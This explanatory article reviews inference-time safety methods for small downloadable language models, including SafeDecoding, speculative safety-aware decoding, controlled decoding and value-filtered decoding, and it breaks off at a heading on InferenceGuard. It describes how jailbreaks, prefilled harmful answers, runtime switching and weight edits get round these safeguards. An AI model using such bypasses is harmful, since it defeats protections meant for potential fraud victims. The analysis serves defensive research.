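# Limiting dangerous use of small, downloadable language models with inference-time algorithms

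## What small local models are, how they produce text, and what their users control

A language model is a neural network that estimates, for any stretch of text, what is likely to come next. An inference-time algorithm acts on a trained model's output while the model is running. It may change how the software picks each word, choose among several finished answers, or block an answer before anyone reads it. Developers mostly use these algorithms to get better or tidier answers, but the same methods can keep out dangerous material, such as malware or scripts for a fraud campaign. They are appealing as a safety measure partly because they don't require retraining the model.

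An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download and run. Many open-weight models are small, which here means under about 30 billion parameters. Small models can run on a consumer computer, and the smallest can run on a phone. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, uses the same threshold because models below it increasingly run on cheap hardware. When a model runs on a user's own device instead of its developer's servers, the user can decline to run whatever safety algorithm comes with it.

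### From weights to text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and other short strings from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3.8-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, is a convenient example because hobbyists adopted it immediately. The model card from Alibaba's Qwen team lists 27 billion parameters in 64 layers and a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. These parameters, also called weights, are numbers set during training and stored on disk like any other data.

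The weights do nothing by themselves. A user also needs a runtime, the program that loads them and does the arithmetic. For the text so far, the runtime computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers call these scores logits. The runtime then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of inference-time algorithms, give the standard formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

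p(i) = exp(s(i)/τ) / Σ exp(s(j)/τ)

Here s(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is a setting called "temperature". At τ = 1 the formula gives the model's own distribution over next tokens, its base policy. The sampler, one part of the runtime, draws a token at random according to these probabilities. The runtime then adds that token to the text and repeats the computation. An answer of 300 tokens therefore takes 300 draws, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of those draws.

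Suppose the text so far is "The shop opens on" and only four tokens have any real chance of coming next. I invented the logits below and used the formula to calculate the percentages from them.

| Next token | Logit | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 2 | τ = 1, top-k with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4 | 65.7% | 86.7% | 47.4% | 73.1% |
| Tuesday | 3 | 24.2% | 11.7% | 28.7% | 26.9% |
| Friday | 2 | 8.9% | 1.6% | 17.4% | 0 |
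| the | 0 | 1.2% | 0.03% | 6.4% | 0 |

A low temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. As τ approaches zero, the sampler always picks the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding. A high temperature spreads probability more evenly, so unusual continuations become more likely. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Qwen recommends a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20 for its default "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out long working before its answer. With these settings, the sampler keeps at most 20 of about 248,000 tokens at each step, and users consider this normal.

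A decoding constraint is another such operation, a rule in the sampler that removes or reweights tokens to make the output safer. If a rule forbids "Monday", the sampler deletes that row, and at τ = 1 the probabilities of the other three tokens rise to 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. The model's logit for "Monday" is still 4, so the token returns to 65.7% for anyone who runs the same weights without the rule.

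### Tokens, whole answers and outside checks

Deleting a token's row from the table is the most direct form of control, but harm usually belongs to an answer as a whole, and the sampler picks one token at a time. No single token in a fraudulent email is objectionable, for example. Welleck and colleagues describe the general problem that the sampler picks each token before the later ones exist. Some algorithms address this by generating a few tokens ahead. Others add a trained function that predicts some property of the finished answer from the text so far. When that property is safety, the function is a value function, which estimates the probability that the answer will end up safe given the prompt and the text so far. All methods that reweight tokens need the logits or the next-token probabilities, which are available only in the runtime.

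Choosing among whole answers requires much less access to the model. In best-of-N, the simplest version, the software generates N complete answers, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. Welleck and colleagues coined the term "meta-generation" for programs like this, which call an ordinary sampler as a subroutine. These programs often don't need access to the sampler's internals, so they can work with a model that someone else hosts. They use more computing time, since generating ten candidate answers takes roughly ten times as much as generating one.

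A separate program can check text without taking part in generation. For example, a guard model is a second model that classifies a prompt or an output as safe or unsafe, and the surrounding software then passes or blocks the text. If every available answer is bad, such a filter can return nothing, whereas best-of-N still returns the least bad answer unless someone has added a rule for refusing.

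These methods differ in how much computation they need and what they can catch, but all of them run in software around the weights. How well they work against a determined user depends on who controls that software.

### Four levels of user control

A user can have four levels of control over a model, each including the ones before it. With prompt control, the user decides only what text goes in. Sampler control adds the sampling settings, such as temperature and top-k. With runtime control, the user can also rewrite or replace the program that computes the probabilities, draws the tokens and calls any filter. With weight control, the user can also retrain or edit the model's 27 billion weights.

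| What the user can change | Chat website | Hosted programming interface | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sampler settings | Usually not | Some | Yes |
| Runtime code | No | No | Yes |
| Weights file | No | No | Yes |

Providers of hosted models increasingly withhold next-token probabilities, partly for practical reasons and partly for security, as Welleck and colleagues report. The provider implements the sampling algorithm, and the customer can adjust a few of its parameters. Some interfaces also let customers add their own restrictions by listing tokens to ban. Because the provider's restrictions run in code that customers cannot change, a decoding constraint can be a real barrier on a hosted service.

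With a downloaded model, the developer of the weights often does not supply the runtime. Alibaba's Qwen team, for example, publishes weights and configuration files, along with a model card that gives instructions for several interchangeable runtimes, including vLLM and SGLang, and warns that they support different sampler settings. If Alibaba developed an effective decoding constraint, it would apply only where the makers of those runtimes built it in and users left it on. Users could avoid it by choosing a runtime that didn't include it.

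Switching runtimes is also ordinary. For Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*, the testers followed what they describe as their usual routine of building the runtime llama.cpp from its latest source code and downloading a third party's compressed copy of the model. With very long inputs, the first token took roughly 30 minutes to appear on a top-end gaming card, so they switched to another runtime, vLLM. They did this for speed, but the same steps would bypass a safeguard built into a runtime.

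A developer's default settings can reach users even through another company's software. The programmer Simon Willison ran Qwen 3.8 27B in LM Studio, a desktop application, and found that it kept Alibaba's default reasoning setting. At that setting, a request for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle took 21 minutes, so he turned reasoning off and got a worse drawing in a little over two minutes (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*). A safety default would presumably hold for people who never look at the settings or have no reason to change them, but fail for anyone it gets in the way of.

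The software around the weights can change a model's behaviour even when nobody intends it to. Buntz (2026), in *We installed Alibaba's 9-billion-parameter qwen3.5-9b AI on a USB hard drive*, ran a smaller Qwen model from an external drive on a MacBook, with no account or subscription. The model named Google as its maker when asked through one interface, but correctly named Alibaba when asked through another, with the same weights on the same machine. A likely cause is that interfaces commonly add different hidden instructions and settings. A safety test of a model therefore always tests one set of weights inside one particular runtime.

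Changing a model's weights takes more skill than changing a setting, but it often requires no special permission. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets developers use, modify and redistribute the model commercially, subject to the licence's conditions, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. One person can therefore alter the weights, which may include weakening the model's trained refusals, and share the result with thousands of people who lack the skill to do it themselves.

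### Quantisation

Most local users depend on a change to the weights called quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Developers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers, so 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes before the runtime stores anything else. Few home computers have that much fast memory. At four bits, a weight can take only 16 distinct values, so the software groups weights into small blocks and keeps a scaling factor for each block, which recovers much of the lost range. The quantised model approximates the original, and the approximation gets worse with fewer bits per weight.

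Unsloth's *Qwen3.8* guide, from a company that makes quantised copies, lists the total memory that Qwen3.8-27B needs at each precision:

| Precision | Memory |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 56 GB |
| 8-bit | 31 GB |
| 4-bit | 16–19 GB |
| 2-bit | 9–11 GB |
| 1-bit | 7–8 GB |

The popular four-bit version is a 17-gigabyte file that people download over a home connection, as Willison and the testers at Tom's Hardware both did. It fits on a high-end gaming card or a Mac with 24 gigabytes of memory. The runtime also needs memory for the text it is processing, and Tom's Hardware found that long texts could make a well-equipped machine extremely slow.

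Quantisation also rounds the weights, so most people who run a model at home are not using exactly the weights the developer tested. Any safeguard trained into the weights must still work after this rounding.

### How small a capable model can be

This matters more as small models become more capable. Puri measured how fast they are improving, using results for over 5,000 models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. He averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks that cover instruction-following, mathematics, general reasoning and advanced science questions. For each date, he took all the models that exceeded a given average and recorded the 25th percentile of their sizes, so that a single outlier would not determine the result. The size needed for an average of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. That year probably ended around May 2025, the access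 date in the paper's references, although the paper appeared in January 2026. Sizes also fell at the other score levels and when Puri repeated the calculation on each benchmark separately.

A different method gives nearly the same rate. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's "capability density" as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the model's actual parameter count. The highest density among open models doubled about every 3.3 months, or roughly twelvefold a year. The figure depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference model. Both estimates are also less reliable because developers can tune a model to do well on well-known tests. Puri concedes that high benchmark scores do not necessarily mean a model is useful and that many people suspect this kind of tuning.

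A second reason to read the trend narrowly is that obscure facts do not seem to pack into fewer parameters as training methods improve, although skills such as reasoning and following instructions do. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 questions, at seven levels of obscurity, about facts that a model must have stored because it cannot work them out. If facts compressed as fast as the density estimates imply, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 dated open-weight models, it rose by 0.13 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Earlier studies that Li cites put a model's storage capacity at between roughly two and four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and better training cannot overcome a limit of that kind.

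So a small model may write a persuasive message or a working program about as well as a much larger one did a year or two before, but lack the rare technical detail that some dangerous tasks depend on. This lack reduces the risk only a little, because a user can paste in a document or connect the model to a search engine. Li cites work in which models succeeded with retrieved text where their own memory had failed.

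In April 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis reported in *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* that two open-weight models with fewer than 32 billion parameters had matched versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the company's general index, and that both could run on a MacBook once quantised. Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-5 at its medium setting each scored 42 points. But on a test of factual recall that penalises confident errors, the Qwen model scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10.

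By November 2026, Qwen3.8-27B led the models under 30 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* gives it 303 points on a newer index, just behind the slightly larger Nanbeige4.3-33B at 306. K2 Horizon 7B, from the Institute of Foundation Models, has about a quarter as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B but scores 263, the same as Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning switched off. Among models that fit on a phone, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* ranks K2 Horizon 3.7B first at 242 and MiniCPM5-2B second at 221.

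Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that anyone with one top gaming card could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. This gives developers a rough deadline, because a dangerous ability that appears today in a large hosted model, behind the provider's filters, may be available on home computers about a year later with no provider to filter it.

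### What the RAND simulations found

Puri also estimated how much computing power a malicious user would need for four kinds of campaign, basing the scale of each on reported cases. One was a phishing attack on a company with about 1,000 employees, modelled on a 2015 fraud that cost the network-equipment maker Ubiquiti over $46 million. Another was modelled on a botnet of 13,000 accounts that posted some 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum. The other two were telephone fraud with a cloned voice and the mass production of fake nude images for blackmail.

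He broke each campaign into units, such as one email, one image or a few seconds of speech, and measured what small models needed to produce each unit on an NVIDIA V100, an older data-centre chip. He then ran many simulations with varying model sizes, message lengths and timescales, and widened the ranges tenfold at each end to allow for what he had left out. For every campaign, a large part of the range fell within what one V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, can deliver. Ten second-hand V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars in total, would exceed the upper estimate for every campaign.

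The result is believable given ordinary experience with a local model. Willison's pelican took 21 minutes and about 25,500 tokens, or about 20 tokens a second. At that speed, one machine could write 65,000 posts of 100 tokens each in less than four days, well within the two weeks the botnet had.

The simulations measure computing power, not whether the campaigns would succeed. Puri assumed models of under 30 billion parameters, and he acknowledges that nobody has fully proven that models of this size perform well enough to carry the campaigns out. He argues that if they can't yet, they probably will soon. His evidence is uneven. He cites an experiment in which open models as small as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human comparison group, which bears directly on the botnet. For phishing, he relies on tests of Claude 3.5, a closed model from Anthropic, and argues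 that small open models have since overtaken it in a public ranking of chatbots, but that ranking reflects general popularity rather than skill at phishing. The blackmail images and the cloned voice come from image and speech models, so controls on a language model's tokens would not affect them.

Small models are still a reason for concern despite these objections, though a weaker one than the paper's title suggests. Hardware is no longer much of an obstacle to text-based fraud and propaganda at the scale of known campaigns, and text quality probably won't be one for long. Governments can't easily restore the hardware obstacle by restricting chips. Puri found that ordinary scientific and commercial work needed more computing power than the campaigns did, so a limit tight enough to stop the fraud would stop the research first.

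That leaves controls on the model and its output. Puri points to a problem with these controls that exists even when users cannot modify the software. Scripts for a telephone scam and an honest sales call may contain much the same words. A filter that looks for toxic language would struggle to tell them apart, because what makes the scam a crime is mostly not in the text.

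## Constrain the choice of each token

Constraining decoding requires an estimate of which next tokens lead towards harm before the rest of the answer is generated. Some researchers get this estimate from a second language model trained to refuse. Others train a value function on complete answers labelled for safety.

### Mixing in a safety-tuned model

In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) started by examining the next-token probabilities of Vicuna-7B, a 2023 chat model, during a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's trained refusals). "Sure" was by far the most likely first word of the reply, but common openings of a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "I", were still among the top tokens. A sampler could therefore bring the refusal back by raising the probability of these refusal tokens.

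To find those tokens automatically, Xu and colleagues trained a copy of the model, which they call the expert, to refuse more firmly. They collected 36 harmful requests in 18 categories, had the original model answer them, and used GPT-4 to keep only the answers that properly refused. The copy then trained on those refusals. During generation, the runtime computes next-token probabilities from both models. The sampler takes the top k tokens from each and keeps the ones on both lists, with k just large enough to leave a set minimum number of shared tokens. Each remaining token x gets the weight

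P(x) = p(x) + α(p′(x) − p(x))

where p is the original model's probability, p′ is the expert's, and α sets the strength. The sampler then converts the weights into probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and "Sorry" 0.1, while the expert gives them 0.2 and 0.7. With α = 0.8, the weights are 0.32 and 0.58, and after rescaling, the probability of "Sure" falls from 80% to 36%. At α = 1 the weights equal the expert's probabilities, and above 1 they move past those probabilities and can become negative. For a harmless request the two models mostly agree, so p′ − p is small and the rule changes little.

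The sampler applies this rule only to the first few tokens of the answer, then samples normally. Xu and colleagues chose this design because earlier research had found that an attacker often needs only to make the model begin by agreeing. Using the rule throughout would also slow the model down and could make it overcautious. They tested the method on five open models, each with 7 billion parameters, against six kinds of jailbreak, and report that it beat six other defences.

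That choice leaves the method weak when a harmful answer has already begun. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, added the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmful answer after each of 330 harmful requests. SafeDecoding made almost no difference. With 20 tokens added, Llama 2 7B went on to give a harmful answer 34.6% of the time with the defence and 34.2% without it. The expert had learned to refuse at the start of an answer, which doesn't help much when the answer is already under way.

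Wang and colleagues wanted to create an expert that could break off a harmful answer partway through, without having to retrain the large model. They trained TinyLlama, which has only 1.1 billion parameters, on examples of recovery from a harmful start. When they put TinyLlama straight into the mixing formula, an α high enough to pass on the safer behaviour also made the combined system much worse at mathematics, because the small model is bad at predicting the next step of a calculation.

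To solve this, they vary the mixture according to how much the two models agree. They measure agreement with speculative sampling, a standard way to speed up generation. The small model drafts three tokens, and the large model checks all three in one pass, which takes less time than producing them one by one. The "match ratio" is the share of recent tokens that came from accepted drafts. In their tests, it was clearly higher on mathematics questions than on harmful requests, especially near the start of the answer.

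The sampler recalculates this ratio every seven tokens. It starts in a mode called Intersection, which resembles SafeDecoding but uses the large model's own list of tokens when none of the large model's first choices is on both lists. When the ratio is low, the sampler switches to a mode called Union. This mode admits the top ten tokens from either model, so the sampler can choose a refusal that the large model ranks low. It also gives the expert more weight, raising α from 0.3 to 0.8 for the Llama 2 models.

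The table gives results for harmful requests followed by 20 tokens of a harmful answer, and scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Model | Harmful answers, no defence | SafeDecoding | Speculative method | GSM8K, no defence | GSM8K, speculative method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.2% | 34.6% | 5.8% | 15.9% | 13.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.4% | 30.6% | 5.5% | 32.3% | 26.5% |
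| Vicuna 7B | 68.8% | 68.8% | 10.3% | 24.6% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8% | Not reported | 5.9% | 81.8% | 75.2% |

The safety gains are large. Llama 2 13B lost almost a fifth of its mathematics score, so Wang and colleagues' description of the models' usefulness as largely intact is too favourable for that model. Their speculative method still did far less damage than retraining Llama 3.1 8B directly for the same behaviour, which cut its score from 81.8% to 10.3%. The method also added few false refusals. On harmless questions about sensitive subjects, Llama 2 7B wrongly refused 20.0% with no defence, 20.8% with the speculative method and 28.4% with SafeDecoding, as judged by a language model.

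On Vicuna, SafeDecoding did better than the speculative method when the attack was in the prompt. Against three published jailbreak methods, it held harmful answers to 4%, 0% and 0%, compared with 18%, 10% and 8%. Wang and colleagues suspect the speculative method did worse because TinyLlama and Vicuna differ too much in conversational style. Raising α in Intersection mode from 0.4 to 0.6 also unexpectedly increased harmful continuations on Llama 2 7B from 5.5% to 8.2%. They suggest that stronger mixing can make the combined system agree with the expert even on harmful questions, which keeps the match ratio high and delays the switch to Union.

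### Reweighting by expected safety

Disagreement between two models is an indirect sign of danger, whereas a value function directly estimates the probability that the finished answer will be safe. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) worked out how a sampler should use such an estimate while staying close to the base policy. Their method works with any score for a finished answer, including safety.

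At each step, they look for the next-token distribution q that maximises

λ × (expected value after the next token − current value) − KL(q‖π)

where π is the base policy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The setting λ determines how much drift from the base policy a given gain in value is worth. To solve this, set the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero, while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. This gives log(q(y)/π(y)) = λV(y) + a constant, and therefore

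q(y) ∝ π(y) exp(λV(y))

Here V(y) is the value of the text so far with token y added. The method multiplies each token's base probability by a factor that grows with V(y). When λ = 0, the base probabilities are unchanged.

The hard part is learning V. In the simplest training method, the base model writes complete answers, a scoring function grades each one, and V is trained to predict that grade from every partial version of the answer. Mudgal and colleagues also give a method that can learn from answers written by something other than the base model. This method uses the fact that the value of a partial answer equals the average value after one more token, weighted by the base model's probabilities.

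Tests of the approach used a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with rewards for longer answers, better summaries and a combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. No test targeted safety alone, so the results are better evidence for steering in general than for preventing harm. A value function trained with one base model also worked on a different one without more training, so a single developer might be able to supply a safety scorer for several open-weight models.

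The table shows a single step with four possible tokens, A to D, whose probabilities and values are invented for illustration. A and B are likely to lead to safe answers, while C and D are likely to lead to harmful ones. The last column shows the probabilities after deleting every token whose value is below a threshold of 0.5 and rescaling the rest.

| Token | Base probability | Value | Reweighted, λ = 2 | Reweighted, λ = 10 | Threshold of 0.5 |
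|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.615 | 0.733 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.334 | 0.267 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.041 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.010 | below 0.0001 | 0 |

Reweighting with λ = 2 cuts the chance of picking C or D from 20% to about 5%. But an answer contains many tokens, and over ten steps like this one, the chance of picking C or D at least once would be about 41%. Setting λ to 10 nearly removes both tokens, but it also changes the ratio of A's probability to B's from 5:3 in the base model to 11:4, even though both tokens are almost equally safe. The threshold removes C and D completely and leaves the ratio at 5:3.

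### Removing low-value tokens

In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) build their method on this threshold, which they call c. They prove that, of all distributions that never pick a token with a value below c, the filtered distribution is the closest to the base policy in KL divergence. They also prove that filtering cannot lower the expected safety of the answer. A partial answer's current value is the average of its possible next values, so when the current value is at least c, removing values below c cannot lower that average.

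With an exact value function, any threshold above zero would block every unsafe answer, because a finished answer has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not. The filter would also never get stuck once the text was above the threshold. The text's current value is the average over possible next tokens, so at least one of them must have a value at least as high. In practice, unsafe answers get through because of approximations, such as errors in the estimated values or a limit on how many tokens the sampler tries.

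Even if this method prevented every unsafe answer, it could still spoil many harmless ones. The value of a safe answer can dip partway through, for example when a chemistry explanation mentions something explosive before explaining how to store it. If the value falls below c, the filter changes an answer that would have ended safely anyway. Einbinder and colleagues derive a limit on how often these false interventions can happen.

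Take one prompt, and let p be the probability that the base model answers it safely. Before any text exists, the value V₀ equals p. As the answer grows, track the quantity

Sₜ = [(1 − Vₜ)/Vₜ] × [p/(1 − p)]

By Bayes' rule, Sₜ equals the probability of the text so far among answers that end unsafely, divided by its probability among answers that end safely. It starts at 1 and rises as the text looks more like the beginning of an unsafe answer.

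Among answers that end safely, Sₜ is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next token equals its current value. Each possible next token multiplies Sₜ by the token's probability in unsafe answers divided by its probability in safe ones. The average multiplier across safe answers weights each of these ratios by the token's probability in safe answers. The denominators cancel, so the average is the sum of the token probabilities in unsafe answers, which is 1.

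Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, applies to any such process that starts at 1 and never goes negative. The probability that the process ever reaches a level L is at most 1/L. For example, a gambler who starts a fair game with £1 has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding £10. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at £10 would end with more than £1 on average, and the game would not be fair.

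The value Vₜ falls below c exactly when Sₜ rises above [(1 − c)/c] × [p/(1 − p)]. Using that level as L gives, for one prompt,

P(value ever falls below c, given a safe answer) ≤ [c/(1 − c)] × [(1 − p)/p]

Averaging over prompts gives the theorem that the false intervention rate is at most c/(1 − c) times the mean of (1 − p)/p over safe answers.

This mean equals the overall share of unsafe answers divided by the overall share of safe ones, because a prompt contributes safe answers in proportion to p, and p × (1 − p)/p is 1 − p. If the base model is safe 84% of the time, the ratio is 0.16/0.84, or about 0.19. False interventions then occur in at most 19% of safe answers with a threshold of 0.5, and in at most 4.8% with a threshold of 0.2. At 0.9 the limit is 171%, which is uninformative because the rate can't exceed 100% anyway.

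The bound can be loose. If the four tokens in the table are the candidates for the first token of an answer, p is 0.7775. The bound at a threshold of 0.5 is then about 29%, but only about 4% of the safe answers would start with C or D. The gap arises partly because the bound also covers every later token.

### Estimated values and calibration

Nobody has the exact value function, so Einbinder and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate it from the base model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes while processing text. For each dataset, they took 5,000 prompts, generated 16 or 24 answers to each, and had another language model label every answer safe or unsafe. The network learned to predict an answer's label from the hidden state at each token.

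The martingale argument holds for the true values, whose expected change is always zero, but it fails for these estimates because they contain errors. A network that consistently scores too low would push many safe answers below the threshold. Random errors can also push safe answers below it, because the filter acts on the lowest score in the whole answer, and a long answer gives an error many chances to occur. On average, the estimates differed from the observed frequency of safe answers by 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the part of the answer.

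Einbinder and colleagues therefore choose the threshold by experiment, using a method called conformal risk control. They collect safe answers from the base model and record the lowest estimated value each one reaches. They then choose a target rate of false interventions, α (unrelated to the mixing strength above), and set the threshold so that the share of recorded values below it is slightly less than α. With 860 safe answers and a target of 5%, at most 42 can fall below the threshold. This guarantees that the rate of false interventions on new safe answers is, on average, no higher than α, however bad the estimates are, as long as the new answers come from the same population as the recorded ones.

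This guarantee only limits false interventions against honest users. A value function that produced random numbers could also meet the 5% target, because calibration would lower the threshold until the filter hardly ever acted and so blocked hardly any harm. How much safety a developer gets for a given rate of false interventions depends on the quality of the estimates, and no theorem in the paper guarantees a minimum level of safety when the values are estimated.

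A hard threshold ignores small errors, whereas under reweighting every error changes the probabilities at least slightly. In the four-token example, errors of less than 0.3 would leave the filter's choices unchanged, since C would still score below 0.5. But if C's estimated value rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the filter admits it in full, and C gets about 16% of the probability. Thresholds work best when most tokens are clearly safe or clearly unsafe.

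### The experiments on value-filtered decoding

Einbinder and colleagues list three base models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 4 E4B. They took prompts from HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, which are public datasets for training and testing safe behaviour. They compared their filter with ordinary sampling and with three other methods that used the same value estimates as the filter: Controlled Decoding, ARGS and CARDS. ARGS adds a multiple of the value to each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. CARDS accepts or rejects candidates at random, and is more likely to accept those with higher values.

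The filter raised the share of harmless answers on every dataset. These figures come from the test in which the researchers matched it against Controlled Decoding:

| Dataset | Ordinary sampling | Controlled Decoding | Value filter | Target false intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.84 | 0.905 | 0.935 | 0.45 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.76 | 0.795 | 0.935 | 0.85 |
| BeaverTails | 0.86 | 0.885 | 0.925 | 0.65 |

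Unsafe answers fell by about 59% on HH-RLHF, 73% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 46% on BeaverTails. The filter outperformed Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons, 12 of which added random noise to the value estimates. There are two reasons to be cautious about this advantage. The standard errors, of roughly two percentage points, imply about 200 answers per setting, so the three-point lead on HH-RLHF could be chance. The researchers also ran Controlled Decoding at λ = 0.2, the weakest of the five settings they tried elsewhere. They chose it to match the two methods' estimated safety constraints, but in the four-token example it would only reduce the combined probability of C and D from 20% under ordinary sampling to 17.7%.

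The last column of the table is a bigger problem. A target of 0.45 lets the filter change almost half of the answers that were already safe, and a target of 0.85 lets it change most of them. Results at other targets show how much of the safety gain depends on this:

| Target | HH-RLHF: harmless | HH-RLHF: unchanged | BeaverTails: harmless | BeaverTails: unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.830 | 83% | 0.865 | 85% |
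| 0.25 | 0.895 | 64% | 0.855 | 69% |
| 0.45 | 0.935 | 44% | 0.900 | 48% |
| 0.65 | 0.960 | 31% | 0.925 | 31% |
| 0.85 | 0.960 | 13% | 0.950 | 15% |

At a target of 5%, which a developer might accept in a product, the filter made no measurable difference to safety on either dataset. On BeaverTails, safety improved only when the target reached about 45%. The filter was more selective than its rivals, which changed every answer, and its answers stayed closer in meaning to the base model's. But at the settings that clearly improve safety, it rewrites most of the model's output.

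Changing an answer doesn't necessarily make it worse. Helpfulness on HH-RLHF fell only from 0.50 at the 5% target to 0.45 at the 45% target. Part of that fall may be due to the filter working as intended, because the judge was instructed to count compliance with a criminal request as helpful.

The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled the answers used to train the value function and then decided whether the filtered answers were harmless. The value function therefore learns the judge's mistakes, and the final test cannot reveal them. When Einbinder and colleagues compared the judge with human labels, the two agreed on 256 of 280 examples (91.4%), but they had adjusted the judge's instructions by hand to improve agreement. The 8.6% disagreement rate is also about as large as the gain on BeaverTails. Having a different model or human readers score the filtered answers would be a much better test.

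The instructions also tell the judge to assess only the text of the reply, not the user's request. Any reply that contains a slur counts as unsafe, even if it quotes the slur to condemn it. A polite message asking an employee to update payment details would probably count as safe, in which case the filter would have learned to give a high value to the kind of text a fraudster wants.

In three of the six examples that Einbinder and colleagues print, the base model's answer was safe and the filtered answer was unsafe. They chose the examples to illustrate failures as well as successes, so this proportion does not estimate how often the filter fails. When asked about petrol bombs, the base model steered the user towards legal projects, while the filtered version gave a warning and then started to describe the device. This suggests that a disclaimer can keep the estimated value high just before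 the harmful part begins.

Many of the test prompts asked for help with something harmful, but the researchers used no jailbreaks or other prompts designed to mislead the value function or make the base model overwhelmingly likely to comply. The noise they added was random, unlike the errors an attacker would cause. Both mixing methods were tested against deliberate attacks, so there is better evidence of how well those methods withstand them.

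Jailbreaks matter particularly here because of how the software filters tokens. Checking the value of every token in the vocabulary would be slow, so the sampler draws one token from the base policy and checks its value. If the value is too low, the sampler draws up to 39 more and accepts the first that passes. If all 40 fail, it uses the one with the highest value anyway. At the settings in the results table, this fallback occurred in about 4% to 7% of answers, which is close to the share that remained unsafe. Einbinder and colleagues do not report whether the answers that used the fallback were also the unsafe ones.

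A successful jailbreak could make the fallback far more common. If a harmful token has 99% of the probability, all 40 draws will produce it 67% of the time, and the sampler will then accept it. This resembles what Xu and colleagues saw in Vicuna, where "Sure" dominated the list and refusals ranked lower. A mixing method can raise the probability of those refusals directly, but the value filter has to draw one by chance. A developer could address this by ending the answer or inserting a refusal when every candidate fails, though this would interrupt more answers. The change would work only on devices whose users keep the modified sampler.

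## Search for an answer that stays within a harm budget

Value-filtered decoding gets stuck when all 40 candidate tokens fail its check, and drawing more tokens at the same point may not help. Suppose a model has written most of an email warning an employee about a suspended payroll account. Every word passed the check when the sampler picked it, but now almost every natural continuation is a request for a password. The problem began several sentences earlier, and the sampler cannot go back to fix it because it only adds tokens. A search algorithm avoids some of these dead ends by keeping several continuations open and comparing them after more text has been written.

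### Best-of-N and beam search

Best-of-N compares complete answers, so it doesn't need to predict how a partial answer will end. If a model answers a prompt safely 30% of the time, the chance of at least one safe answer in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. But if it answers safely only once in a thousand attempts, ten samples will include a safe answer about 1% of the time. Best-of-N also wastes computation, because it finishes answers that went wrong in the first sentence.

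Beam search compares answers before they are finished. The runtime extends several partial answers (called beams) by a token or a short block of text, scores them, keeps the best few and repeats. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) gives a simple version for a model trained to produce a special marker when text may be unsafe. At each step, the runtime looks one token ahead and discards the half of the beams most likely to produce the marker. From the rest, it keeps those to which the model assigns the highest probability. Because this rule always discards half, it can remove harmless beams when all of them are safe and keep harmful ones when all of them are unsafe.

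*C-SafeGen* (2026) divides an answer into separate claims and has a guard model check each one. If the guard model doesn't favour the acceptable categories by a wide enough margin, the algorithm backtracks to an earlier point in the text. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the required margin, and therefore the trade-off between speed and strictness.

### How InferenceGuard tracks the budget

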